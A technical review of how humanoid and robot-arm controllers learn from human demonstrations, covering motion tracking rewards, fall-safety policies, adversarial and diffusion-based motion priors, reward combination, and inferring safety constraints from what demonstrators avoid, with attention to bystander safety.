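The program converts the movement for a robot hand by matching the places where fingers touch the object instead of copying joint angles. It applies a penalty when a chosen fingertip point is more than 1 cm from the recorded contact. A second correction policy then adapts the movement to the robot's motors. Yang and colleagues tested 200 converted movements on four simulated hands.

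| Robot hand | Replay of the converted movement | With learned corrections |
|---|---|---|
| DexHand 021 | 0.5% | 79.0% |
| DexHand 021Pro | 3.5% | 80.0% |
| Shadow Hand | 14.5% | 82.5% |
| Allegro Hand | 50.0% | 76.5% |

The policies then ran on two real arms with DexHand 021 hands, without any training on the hardware. The robot stacked paper cups in 7 of 10 attempts, poured water without spilling in 6, passed a bottle between its hands and stood it up in 5, and flipped a bottle in one hand in 3. The failure rate for pouring is reasonable for research with water but would be dangerous with hot coffee.

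### The tracking reward

The usual way to train a policy to follow a converted movement comes from computer animation. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, taught simulated characters to perform cartwheels, spin kicks and backflips from single recordings. They combined two rewards:

r = w_I r_imitation + w_G r_task

The task reward might be for hitting a target with a kick. The imitation reward compares the character with the recording in four ways: joint angles, joint velocities, the positions of the hands and feet, and the position of the centre of mass. Each comparison produces a score of the form

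exp( −e² / σ )

where e is the error and σ sets how much error the score tolerates. The score is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows.

*Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a method for training humanoids, uses σ = 0.1 for joint angles. If the elbow is off by 0.2 radians and every other joint is exact, the score is exp(−0.04 / 0.1) = 0.67.

| Error in one joint | Score |
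|---|---|
| 0.1 radians (6°) | 0.90 |
| 0.2 radians (11°) | 0.67 |
| 0.5 radians (29°) | 0.08 |
| 1 radian (57°) | 0.00005 |

An elbow that is off by a radian earns almost no reward, and moving it a little closer barely changes that. Early in training, the character therefore gets very little guidance in the hardest parts of a movement. Peng and colleagues solved this by starting each practice attempt from a random moment in the recording, so the character sometimes begins in the middle of a backflip. It can then learn that this part earns a high reward before it can take off.

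They also used early termination, which ends an attempt once the character falls. Because the imitation scores are never negative, ending early means losing future reward. Early termination also keeps the training data from filling up with attempts in which the character struggles on the ground. According to Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), a post from the same project, the character learning a backflip just hopped backwards when every attempt started at the beginning of the movement. Without early termination, it fell over and mimed the rest of the flip on the floor.

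Early termination has a drawback for real robots, because a policy that never practises after a fall doesn't learn to get up. *Stubborn* therefore gives each step a 0.5% chance of ending the attempt while the robot is far from the recorded height or orientation. At 50 steps a second, this gives the robot four seconds on average to recover. In a test with 40 hard pushes during a simulated dance, the policy returned to accurate tracking after 90% of them, compared with 55% for a version without this rule.

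A fixed four-second deadline did even better on this test, at 97.5%. But the robot sometimes stood still during a difficult part of the dance and then resumed. Yang and colleagues point out that a high recovery rate does not prove that a robot follows the whole movement.

### Large tracking systems for humanoids

DeepMimic trained a separate policy for most movements. Recent systems train one policy on a large collection of movements, so that it can also follow movements it was not trained on. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 700 hours of motion capture, or more than 100 million frames. Its largest network, with 42 million parameters, took about a week to train on 128 graphics processors.

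In simulation, the policy completed 99.6% of 7,016 clips from categories of movement that were absent from the training data, with an average position error of 23.8 mm. A smaller network with 1.2 million parameters still completed 98.0% with an error of 27.7 mm, though it failed about five times as often.

In a second simulator, *SONIC* completed 98.5% of the same clips, compared with 82.0% for an earlier method, BeyondMimic. Part of that gap may come from the data, because the team trained BeyondMimic on a different, smaller collection of movements.

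The policy also worked on a real G1. The table compares 124 movements in simulation and on the robot.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Movements completed | 124 | 123 |
| Average position error | 22.3 mm | 25.7 mm |
| Error in the upper body | 21.8 mm | 22.2 mm |
| Error in the feet | 29.0 mm | 53.7 mm |

These are strong results for copying human movement, but they give little information about where the robot is in a room. Luo and colleagues measured position errors relative to the robot's pelvis, and counted a movement as a failure only if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot was more than 25 cm off. A robot could drift half a metre to the side, towards a bystander, and still have a tracking error of 2 cm. The team chose these measures because the policy is meant to reproduce body movement, not a path across the floor.

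### Learning to fall from people

Falling safely is a behaviour that people can demonstrate but engineers struggle to describe in a reward. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered a 42 kg, 1.38 m tall humanoid with pads that are soft in normal use and stiffen on impact. They then tried to train a policy to land on the pads using only hand-written rewards, but training did not converge. The team attributes this to the number of joints and the abrupt changes in force when the body hits the ground.

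An expert wearing the same padding then demonstrated controlled falls in front of a single video camera. The team converted the movements with GMR and trained a policy to track them. They added a reward for landing on suitable body parts, such as the forearms, and ended attempts in which the head hit the ground dangerously. Training succeeded this time, and when someone pushed the real robot, it landed on its padded knees first and used its arms to slow the fall.

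However, the study compared impacts on the robot with and without pads in the same falls and blows, so its measurements show the effect of the padding rather than of the learned fall.

| Test | Measurement | Without pads | With pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falls | Median pressure on the robot | 19.5 MPa | 11.3 MPa |
| Push to the floor | Highest pressure on the floor | 122.8 MPa | 71.6 MPa |
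| Arm hitting a punching bag | Highest pressure on the bag | 19.4 MPa | 8.0 MPa |

The first row is about protecting the robot, which survived more than 30 falls with pads but broke after one or two hard falls without them. The punching bag test is the study's closest measure of the danger to a bystander. The pads reduced the highest pressure by 59%, to 8.0 MPa (800 N/cm²), which is still above the 600 N/cm² that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief knock to the hand or fingers. The comparison is rough, because a punching bag is not a human body and the pressure depends on how fast the arm moves, but it suggests that a padded humanoid could hurt someone.

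*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy called VIGOR that also uses a depth camera. The team filmed people falling and getting up on flat ground and kept nine good recordings. They used about five poses a second from each recording, rather than every frame, and rewarded the robot for matching the shape of those poses relative to its own pelvis. This left it free to adapt to stairs, slopes and wavy ground in the simulator.

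With this looser form of tracking, which matches relative poses, a training version of the policy that had full information about the terrain recovered from 96.3% of falls. It recovered from only 70.4% when it had to match exact positions in the simulated world.

The final policy, which used the camera and the robot's own body sensors, recovered from 91.3% of simulated falls. A version without the camera recovered from 80.6% and fell again more often. Azulay and colleagues also report a peak contact force of 2.0 kilonewtons for VIGOR, compared with 2.4 for a version that processed the target pose and the terrain separately. VIGOR's peak force is about six times the weight of a G1, and the limit for a brief knock to a person's chest is 0.28 kilonewtons.

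The team measured this force between the robot and the terrain, so it mainly indicates the risk of damage to the robot, not how hard the robot would hit a person, whose body would give way more than a stair. On a real G1, the team ran five trials for each combination of surface and push. In sideways falls and diagonal falls towards stairs, the version without a camera sometimes stood up again after a dangerous impact to its upper body, while VIGOR more often avoided such impacts.

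None of the trials included a bystander. The policy learned to use the camera to find nearby surfaces that can support the robot, but only in scenes that contained nothing but terrain, so the robot might try to lean on a person beside it. A fall that is gentle on the robot can also be the wrong choice if someone is where it will land. A later section discusses how a robot might choose between continuing, stopping and falling.

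### What happens when someone gets in the way

A tracking policy that cannot sense a person will continue the movement when someone steps into its path. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HumanX*, taught a G1 several basketball skills, each from a single video. For some of these skills, the policy sensed only the robot's own body. The robot completed 8 of 10 jump shots and 7 of 10 layups without any information about the ball, the hoop or anyone nearby. In an empty room, this is an impressive demonstration of balance and timing. If a child ran under the basket, nothing in the policy's input would reveal it until they collided. (A later section covers an incident in which a robot kicked a child.)

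Even a collision might not stop the movement. Wang and colleagues applied random forces to the robot during training, a common practice for tracking systems, so that it would learn to keep moving after a disturbance. This makes falls less likely, which is safer for bystanders. But if the robot's arm presses against a person, the policy may respond as it would to any other disturbance and push through.

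A robot that senses a person doesn't necessarily avoid them. In another *HumanX* experiment, a motion-capture system tracked a human opponent while the robot blocked the person's punches and struck back, succeeding in 37 of 50 trials. The policy used the tracking data to perform the skill it had been shown, which was fighting. The sensing was also fragile because it depended on 14 cameras around a small room. Without simulated signal loss during training, the robot could collapse when the cameras lost track of an object.

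The reward can discourage caution. Suppose the arm with the cup is following a recorded hand that moves at 0.6 m/s, and it pauses for half a second because the seated person reaches across the table. The recording continues, so the robot's hand falls 30 cm behind. *Stubborn* scores position errors with σ = 0.01 m², which gives exp(−0.3² / 0.01) = 0.0001, almost no reward. To get the full score again before the movement ends, the arm has to catch up by moving faster than the demonstrator did, while the person's hand may still be nearby. If early termination depends on the same error, the pause may end the attempt. A designer could slow the recording whenever someone comes close, but this requires a sensor and a rule that the recording doesn't provide.

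Tracking also copies mistakes in the recording. If retargeting leaves a planted foot sliding, the policy is rewarded for sliding it. Wang and colleagues chose GMR for retargeting motions to their falling robot partly because other tools produced more floating bodies and sliding feet. Better retargeting can remove such faults, but it preserves a demonstrator's unsafe habits, and a policy that tracks more accurately copies those habits more closely.

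A user or program has to choose the recording and decide when it starts. In *DeepMimic*, the policy receives a number that rises from 0 to 1 to mark its progress through the movement. *SONIC* replaces the fixed clip with a planner that generates the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement from the user's commands and can update it every tenth of a second. This lets the user redirect the robot quickly, but the user or another program still has to notice a person nearby and change the command. A motion prior, covered in the next section, removes the need to track progress through a recording because it scores whether a movement looks human without specifying which pose should come next.

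## Rewarding resemblance to human movement

People rarely place a cup the same way twice, and nearly all of their movements look human. A tracking reward compares the robot's movement with one recording and penalises any difference, even one that suits the task better. A motion prior is a model trained on many recorded movements that scores how closely a new movement resembles them. Designers turn this score into a style reward, which covers how the robot moves, and combine it with the task reward. The policy can then choose its own movements and their timing.

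### Learning the reward from recordings

The idea builds on generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. A network called a discriminator is trained to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's attempts, and the policy receives reward when the discriminator classifies its attempts as demonstrations. The original method compared states and actions, but motion capture contains no robot actions. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) showed that states alone are enough, even if the demonstrator's body differs from the simulated one.

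That study also found that the discriminator's inputs affected the quality of movement. When the inputs included joint angles, a simulated humanoid learned to walk with jerky arms. Its movement improved greatly when the discriminator instead received the body's velocity and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, added a task reward and made the training more stable. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors, and Escontrela and colleagues later used the method to train their robot dog. Training repeats a loop:

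1. The policy makes a batch of attempts in a simulator.
2. The discriminator gives each transition, meaning two consecutive states, a score D.
3. The program converts D into a style reward and adds it to the task reward.
4. The discriminator trains on a mixture of recorded transitions and transitions from the policy's attempts.
5. The policy trains on the combined reward.

The discriminator's target score is 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the policy's. Its training minimises

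E_human[ (D − 1)² ] + E_robot[ (D + 1)² ]

where each E is an average over one set of transitions. Suppose a certain transition makes up a share h of the human recordings and a share g of the robot's attempts. The best score for it minimises h(D − 1)² + g(D + 1)², which gives

D = (h − g) / (h + g)

The style reward is then

r_style = max( 0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)² )

| Where the transition occurs | Best D | Style reward |
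|---|---|---|
| Only in the recordings | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as often in the recordings | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the robot's attempts | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only in the robot's attempts | −1 | 0 |

If the arm with the cup flaps its elbow and no person in the recordings does, the discriminator soon scores flapping near −1. Flapping then earns less reward, so the policy does it less, and the discriminator has to distinguish the robot's motion from the recordings by some other difference, such as a wrist that stops too abruptly. If the policy matched the recordings perfectly, the best discriminator would score everything 0, and each step would earn a style reward of 0.75.

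Both networks keep changing, which can make training unstable. Peng and colleagues therefore penalise the discriminator when its score changes steeply around the recorded movements. Without this penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished movements had visible faults. They also keep the policy's old attempts in the discriminator's training data so that the discriminator does not adapt only to the latest batch.

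For every task, the team gave the two rewards equal weight:

r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style

A simulated humanoid trained with 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running learned to change gait with the commanded speed. It walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s, although nothing in the reward specified a gait. Its task score was 0.90 out of 1. With only walking clips, the score fell to 0.46 because the humanoid never ran, even when the task required it. A style reward can therefore reduce task performance if the recordings don't include a suitable movement.

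The policy can also combine movements that no single person demonstrated together. Some clips showed people walking and others showed them punching, and the humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

This freedom makes AMP less exact than tracking. Peng and colleagues trained characters to copy 20 single movements and compared them with characters trained by the tracking method from *DeepMimic*. Once they corrected for timing, tracking had the lower error in 18 cases. Instead of doing the front flip, the AMP character shuffled forwards, which avoided a fall. Tracking can end an attempt when the character strays too far from the recording, but AMP can't, because it has no particular pose to compare the character with.

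AMP is also prone to mode collapse, in which the policy copies only a few of the recorded movements. In principle, the discriminator gives a higher score to the human movements that are missing, but the policy can only learn from that score if it tries them. In Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, the problem appeared as a gait that kept repeating one part of the walking cycle. The team gave the discriminator mirrored copies of all movements and averaged its reward over both versions. On simulated stepping stones, this raised a humanoid's score for left–right symmetry from 0.64 to 0.72.

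### Priors trained once and frozen

Engineers have to retrain an AMP discriminator with every new policy, so they have to keep the recordings. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discriminator with a score-matching motion prior, which trains once on the recordings and then stays fixed. The prior is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from data.

To score the robot, the program takes its last ten frames of movement and adds noise ε. The network receives the noisy movement and estimates the noise as ε̂. Because it trained on human movement, its estimate is accurate when the hidden movement is human-like. If the arm twitches, the network tends to treat part of the twitch as noise and its estimate is worse. The reward falls as the error grows:

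r_style = exp( −w ‖ε̂ − ε‖² )

where w sets how quickly it falls. The program averages the error over three amounts of noise. With light noise, the score is sensitive to small tremors. With heavier noise, it gives better guidance for movements that are far from human.

A small network with 3 million parameters learned 100 walking styles from 20 hours of recordings. Mu and colleagues used it in their method, SMP, to train simulated characters to reach a target in 12 of those styles, including chicken and zombie. A separate classifier recognised the intended style 96% of the time on average, the same as for AMP, which needed a new discriminator for each style. The classifier recognised skipping 65% of the time with SMP, compared with 99% with AMP, and training one of the SMP policies took 11.5 hours, compared with 6.2 with AMP.

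The prior also allowed movements missing from the recordings. In a dodgeball task, a ball flew at the character at 20 to 25 m/s. With a prior trained on recordings of running, which contained no dodging, the character learned to jump and dodge. It scored 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.23 for AMP and 0.28 without a prior. Being hit ended the attempt and all further reward, so the incentive to avoid the ball came entirely from the task reward. A robot arm trained on recordings of people placing cups would similarly need an incentive to avoid a seated person, because the style reward doesn't supply one.

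### Regenerating a human-like version of the robot's movement

Cheng and colleagues developed a flow-matching motion prior (FMP), which gives the policy an explicit movement to imitate. A frozen network generates this movement from what the robot has just done, whereas a tracking reward takes it from a recording.

The program again starts with the last ten frames, which cover 0.2 seconds. It blends this movement x with random noise ε:

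x_noisy = (1 − τ)ε + τx

The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the robot's movement remains after noise is added. The network has learned which direction leads from a noisy movement towards a human one, and the program follows that direction in four small steps. The result, x̂, is a human-like movement close to the robot's own. If the arm trembles while it reaches for the cup, the noise hides the tremble but leaves the overall reach recognisable, so the network produces a smooth reach at about the same stage.

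The style reward depends on the average squared difference e between the two movements:

r_style = exp( −κe / ē )

Here ē is the average difference early in training, and κ sets how strict the reward is. In the tennis task described below, κ was 8. A movement with the early average difference therefore earned a reward of e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, and the policy had to cut the difference to an eighth of that average to earn 0.37.

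If τ is close to 1, the regenerated movement is almost identical to the robot's and there is nothing to correct, but if it is close to 0, the network generates a human movement unrelated to what the robot is doing. Cheng and colleagues used values between 0.4 and 0.8 when training policies. In a separate test, they gave the network deliberately faulty movements. It removed jitter almost completely, but exaggerated movements and falls stayed further from the human data because the recordings contained nothing similar.

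SMP can also be understood as comparing the robot's movement with an estimate of a clean human movement. Because it makes that estimate in one step, it tends to produce the average of all the human movements that fit the noisy input. If both a forehand and a backhand fit, for example, their average is not a usable tennis stroke. FMP takes smaller steps that lead to a single movement, which engineers can inspect to see which movement the reward encourages.

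The network can also receive information about the task, which for tennis was where the racket should meet the ball, which direction the ball should go after the hit, and how much time remained. A well-formed swing made half a second too early then loses style reward, because the regenerated movement shows the robot still preparing to swing.

### Tennis and boxes on a simulated G1

Cheng and colleagues trained the prior on 500 tennis strokes reconstructed from video, then trained a simulated Unitree G1 to return balls to a target. They compared FMP with AMP and SMP, each with and without information about the task. As before, the Fréchet distances are relative to the distance between two sets of the human data.

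| Style reward | Task information | Balls hit | Landing error | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | – | 8% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| AMP | No | 3% | 6.8 m | 9.0 |
| SMP | No | 2% | 8.3 m | 37.7 |
| FMP | No | 7% | 6.9 m | 32.3 |
| AMP | Yes | 59% | 0.82 m | 5.6 |
| SMP | Yes | 80% | 0.43 m | 17.9 |
| FMP | Yes | 81% | 0.44 m | 14.5 |

All three priors failed when they lacked information about the task. The policy could earn the part of the task reward for hitting the ball only within about a tenth of a second of contact, and only if the racket was near the right place, so a policy that moved at random almost never earned it. The priors encouraged human-like movement but did not indicate when to start a backswing, so the policy learned to move like a tennis player but missed nearly every ball.

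With task information, the style reward guided the policy through the whole stroke, which had a much larger effect than the choice of prior. AMP stayed closest to the recordings but hit fewer balls than SMP and FMP, whose hit rates differed by one percentage point. That gap is too small to be meaningful because their rates varied by 5 and 8 points between training runs. FMP had a lower Fréchet distance than SMP.

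The ranking is based on three training runs per method, and Cheng and colleagues implemented the AMP and SMP baselines themselves. They used the same motion data and task reward for every method, which is fair, but specialists in the other methods might have found better settings. One of the three FMP policies used a forehand for almost every ball. When commanded to use a particular stroke, the policies hit the ball cleanly with that stroke only 48% of the time on average.

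FMP may encourage this habit because it builds its reference from the robot's own movement. If the robot already plays forehands and τ is high, the regenerated stroke is usually a forehand too. On a scale from 0 (both strokes equally good) to 1 (only one learned), the imbalance between the two strokes averaged 0.24 at τ = 0.2 and 0.73 at τ = 0.8.

Box carrying gave a similar result with a less demanding reward. The robot had to lift a box weighing up to 1 kg, carry it to a goal and set it down. It succeeded in 43% of attempts with the task reward alone, 55% with an FMP prior that ignored the task and 83% with one that received the positions of the box and the goal. The task-only rate varied by 39 points between runs, so the benefit over using no prior is hard to estimate. Across the same three conditions, the Fréchet distance fell from 352 to 100 to 68.5.

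All these figures come from simulation. The policies also ran on a real G1 without further training, and the robot played both forehands and backhands, but Cheng and colleagues don't report its hit rate. An external motion-capture system tracked the robot and the ball.

*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results with priors that take the situation into account. A robot should usually walk to a nearby target, but it may need to run to a distant one or turn to reach one behind it. An ordinary prior treats all these movements as equally suitable and can pull the policy towards whichever is most common in the recordings.

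Their method doesn't need labels for the recordings. A network looks at the policy's attempts that earned more reward than expected and learns which movements suit which situations. Each recorded movement x then gets a weight in situation c:

w(c, x) = exp( αR(c, x) ) / average of exp( αR(c, x′) ) over all recordings x′

R is the estimated relevance, and α sets how strongly it affects a recording's weight. The average weight is 1, so a recording with a weight of 3 influences the adjusted prior three times as much as an average one. The team added this weighting to AMP and SMP on five simulated tasks, including steering, dodgeball and dribbling. It raised the task score in all ten comparisons, though generally by less with SMP.

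### Exploiting the discriminator

AMP works only while the discriminator keeps learning. Cheng and colleagues trained one AMP policy to reach goals and another to follow steering commands. They then froze each discriminator and used it to train a new policy for the other task. All the policies completed their tasks about equally well, but they moved very differently.

| Style reward | Fréchet distance, goal reaching | Fréchet distance, steering |
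|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 233 | 193 |
| AMP, trained alongside the policy | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| AMP, reused and frozen | 316 | 253 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.84 | 4.11 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.42 | 4.04 |

On average, the reused discriminator did even worse than no style reward, though the runs varied too much to be sure. A discriminator learns to separate human movement from the faults of the policy it was trained with. A new policy makes different faults, and some of them score well by accident. A frozen discriminator never learns to reject these faults, so reinforcement learning makes them more common.

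This can happen even if the task stays the same. In the test with 12 walking styles, Mu and colleagues also tried reusing frozen AMP discriminators. The average share of movement that the classifier recognised as the intended style fell from 96% to 21%. For the aeroplane style, walking with arms spread, the share fell to zero, while the task score stayed at 0.87. The discriminators became worse at telling the policy's movement from the recordings as training continued, and an engineer would not have noticed the problem from the two rewards alone.

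SMP and FMP resist this better because their networks learned from noisy versions of human movement, which cover many poses that people never adopt. But in box carrying, Cheng and colleagues still ended an attempt if the robot's posture or the box's position went too far outside the range of the recordings, because the prior's output would no longer have been meaningful.

### Movement that the reward does not cover

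Even a perfect discriminator can assess only the information it receives. Peng and colleagues found that when they left out joint velocities, a character that should have learned to roll could end up holding a fixed pose on the ground instead. Two consecutive poses contain some information about speed, but not enough to prevent this.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect by leaving parts of the body out of FMP's reward. The simulated robot had to reach goals in 14 walking styles.

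| Body parts in the style reward | Fréchet distance, lower body | Fréchet distance, upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Legs and feet | 9.0 | 735 |
| Waist, arms, torso and wrists | 112 | 17.5 |

Each reward kept the parts it covered fairly close to the human data, but the other parts drifted far from it. The robot still reached all its goals, so nothing in the task corrected the drift. Restricting the reward to some parts can be useful, for example when the arms have to do something the recordings don't show, but designers then need another way to control the other parts.

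AMP's style reward, like the naturalness measures, does not depend on where bystanders are, because its discriminator receives only the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis.

Designers could add a person's position to the task information, since FMP accepts any quantity they can calculate from both the recordings and the simulator. They would need recordings of two people behaving safely around each other.

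Both Peng and colleagues and Mu and colleagues give safety as a reason for wanting natural movement. The AMP study states that natural motions "implicitly encode important properties, such as safety and energy efficiency". The robot-dog experiments directly support the claim about energy efficiency. The safety claim is plausible for violent shaking that could damage the robot, but the experiments in these two studies measure task scores, style and pose error, not harm to people.

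### Combining style with the task

A policy needs a rule for when to give up natural movement for a better result. Suppose placing the cup carefully scores 0.8 for the task and 0.9 for style, while shoving it scores 1 and 0.3. Standing still in a perfectly human pose would score 0 for the task and 1 for style.

AMP's weighted sum with equal weights gives 0.85 for the careful placement and 0.65 for the shove. If the designer raises the task weight to 0.8 and lowers the style weight to 0.2, the shove scores higher, at 0.86 against 0.82. The sum also rewards standing still, which earns 0.5 with equal weights. This can be a problem early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds at the task but can quickly learn to look natural.

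Multiplication removes the reward for looking natural while doing nothing. Cheng and colleagues used this form for walking, along with a factor that discourages abrupt actions:

r = r_task × ( β + (1 − β) r_style )

With the floor β, a policy with poor style still earns some task reward and can learn from it. In the goal-reaching task, β was 0.3.

| Combination | Careful placement | Shove | Standing still |
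|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Sum, task weight 0.8 and style weight 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Product, β = 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0 |

The product still allows the policy to sacrifice style. If the cup is slippery and careful placements often fail, their task score may fall to 0.5. Their reward under the product is then 0.47, less than the shove's 0.51. The equally weighted sum protects style better in this case, since the careful placement still scores 0.70 to the shove's 0.65. With β = 0.3, perfect style multiplies the reward by 3.3 compared with no style, so a movement that raises the task score by a larger factor always earns more, however strange it looks.

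For tennis and box carrying, Cheng and colleagues used a separate critic for each reward. A critic is a network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state. With one critic for the task and one for style, the program can calculate two advantages for every action, rescale each to the same average and spread, and only then add them:

A = λ_task A_task + λ_style A_style

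Scoring each action separately for task and style, in standard deviations from the average, helps when one reward is rare and the other arrives at every step, as in tennis, because the frequent reward no longer outweighs the rare one. The weights for tennis were 1 for the task and 0.7 for style. If an action is one standard deviation better than average for the task and one worse for style, its total is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so training still makes it more likely. A further term discourages abrupt actions.

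All of these rules combine the task and style rewards into one number, so a large enough gain in the task can make up for a loss of naturalness. Changing the weights changes how large that gain must be, but doesn't rule out the tradeoff. Only a constraint does that, by setting a minimum level of naturalness that the policy has to meet, however much task reward it would gain by falling short.

Wen and colleagues used a constraint in a method called ConsMimic, but they applied it to the task:

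maximise V_style subject to V_task ≥ α V_best

V_style and V_task are the expected total style and task rewards, and V_best is the highest V_task seen so far in training. The policy is first trained on the task reward alone to establish V_best. It then maximises V_style while keeping V_task to at least a fraction α of V_best.

The program enforces the constraint by adjusting a number λ, which it uses to weight the two advantages:

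A = σ(λ) A_task + (1 − σ(λ)) A_style

The function σ turns λ into a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, both advantages count equally. If the task value falls below the minimum, λ rises, and at λ = 2 the task has 88% of the weight. Once performance recovers, λ falls again. The policy therefore always learns from a weighted sum, but the weights keep changing until the minimum is met. Wen and colleagues limited the weights this way to make training stable, although this means the constrained problem is solved only approximately.

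In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target, and the demonstrations took a wavy path to it. With α = 1, the arm took the efficient route instead. With α = 0.9, its path was partly wavy, and with α = 0.8, it followed the demonstrations fully.

ConsMimic's advantage over fixed weights was clearest when a simulated humanoid had to climb stairs and cross stepping stones using recordings made on flat ground. When style had half of the total weight, the robot matched the recordings closely but could not handle either terrain. ConsMimic kept the task score close to that of a policy trained on the task alone, and it copied the recorded style better than any other version that could do the task.

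The team also ran a trotting policy on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, for eight rounds at 2 m/s. It did 1,143 joules of mechanical work per round, 14.5% less than the 1,337 joules for a task-only policy. The measurements varied by about 500 joules either way, so confirming the reduction would take more trials.

ConsMimic sets a minimum task score and makes the movement as natural as possible within that limit. In the cup example, the best task score is 1, from the shove. With α = 0.9, the robot has to average at least 0.9, so the most natural behaviour allowed is to shove the cup in half of the attempts and place it carefully in the other half. With α = 0.8, it can place the cup carefully every time. To guarantee natural movement, a designer would have to maximise the task reward subject to a minimum style score instead.

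For physical safety, the constraint would have to apply to something like contact force instead of style. The usual constraint on an average is also too weak. An arm that touches nobody in 99 attempts and hits someone with 2,000 newtons in the next has an average peak force of only 20 newtons. Limiting every contact would rule that out, but a designer first has to know which quantities to limit and where to set the threshold.

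## Inferring limits from what demonstrators avoid

Demonstrations can help designers decide what to limit, because people avoid many hazards without thinking to mention them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of someone who makes toast in a friend's kitchen and doesn't need to be told not to break the plates. If demonstrators pass up an easier way of doing a task, an algorithm can treat this as evidence that something about the easier way is forbidden, and derive a limit (an inferred constraint) from it.

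### What a declined shortcut reveals

Suppose a person walks from S to G on the grid below, and every step earns a reward of −1. The numbers mark the person's first five steps.

```
.  2  3  4  5
S  1  A  B  G
```

The direct route through A and B takes four steps and earns −4, but the person took six steps and earned −6. Someone who wanted the highest reward would have taken the direct route if it were allowed, so at least one of A and B must be forbidden. Cell 1 must be allowed, because the person walked through it.

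Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a general version of this inference. They assume that a demonstration earns the most reward possible within the limits, and consider replacing the next few actions at any point in it with different ones. If the reward from the new actions plus the best reward still available afterwards without breaking a limit is higher than what the demonstrator earned from that point on, the new actions must break a limit. Otherwise the demonstrator could have taken them and earned more.

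People rarely earn the highest reward that the limits allow. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) therefore lets demonstrations fall short of that reward by a fraction δ. The method treats a movement as possibly forbidden only if its reward, reduced by that fraction, is still at least as high as the demonstration's. In the cup example, the careful placement earned 0.8 and the shove earned 1. With δ = 0.1, the shove's reduced reward is 0.9, so the shove looks forbidden. With δ = 0.3, it is 0.7, and the demonstrator may just have been slow. A designer who trusts the demonstrators less would set a higher δ, and the robot could then learn fewer limits from them.

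On the grid, a second task can show which cell is forbidden. Suppose the person has to get from cell 1 to cell 3 and walks through A. If the same limits apply to both tasks, A is allowed, and only one candidate for the forbidden cell remains.

| Forbidden cells | Fits the first task | Fits the second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| A only | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | No |

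### Constrained reinforcement learning and its inverse

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget b:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ b

Here r is the reward, c is a cost, such as 1 for each step in a forbidden cell, and J is the expected total over an attempt. A common algorithm subtracts λc from the reward and adjusts the weight λ during training:

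λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J(π, c) − b ) )

The weight λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If B is forbidden and the budget is zero, the direct route earns −4 − λ and the detour earns −6, so λ rises until it passes 2 and the policy switches to the detour. The designer chooses the budget rather than the weight, which avoids some of the guesswork of hand-written penalties. ConsMimic adjusts its weights in a similar way, but to protect task performance.

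Inverse constraint learning works backwards from demonstrations and a known reward to the cost. It alternates between two steps:

1. Constrained reinforcement learning finds a high-reward policy under the current cost.
2. The program changes the cost so that it is high where the policy goes and low where the demonstrators go.

No cell on the grid has a cost at first, so the policy takes the direct route. A and B are the only cells that the policy visits and the person doesn't, so both are given a cost. The policy then takes the detour, and learning stops because the cost can no longer distinguish the policy's route from the person's. The robot now behaves like the person, but it also avoids A for no reason.

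This overcaution gets worse if the policy acts partly at random, as most do during training. Such a policy occasionally enters every cell it can reach, so the program can penalize every cell the person didn't visit. A robot with such a limit could do little beyond what people had demonstrated.

### Several tasks with the same limits

Kim and colleagues reduce this overcaution by learning one cost from several tasks. Each task has its own reward and policy, but the same cost constrains every policy. In the theoretical version, the method allows only costs under which every demonstrator stays within the limit, so a demonstration that passes through A shows that A is allowed in all the tasks.

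The team tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal. With demonstrations of only one task, the program learned walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate penalty for each task and then combining them also failed. When the program learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls, and the policies matched the demonstrators' performance and violations.

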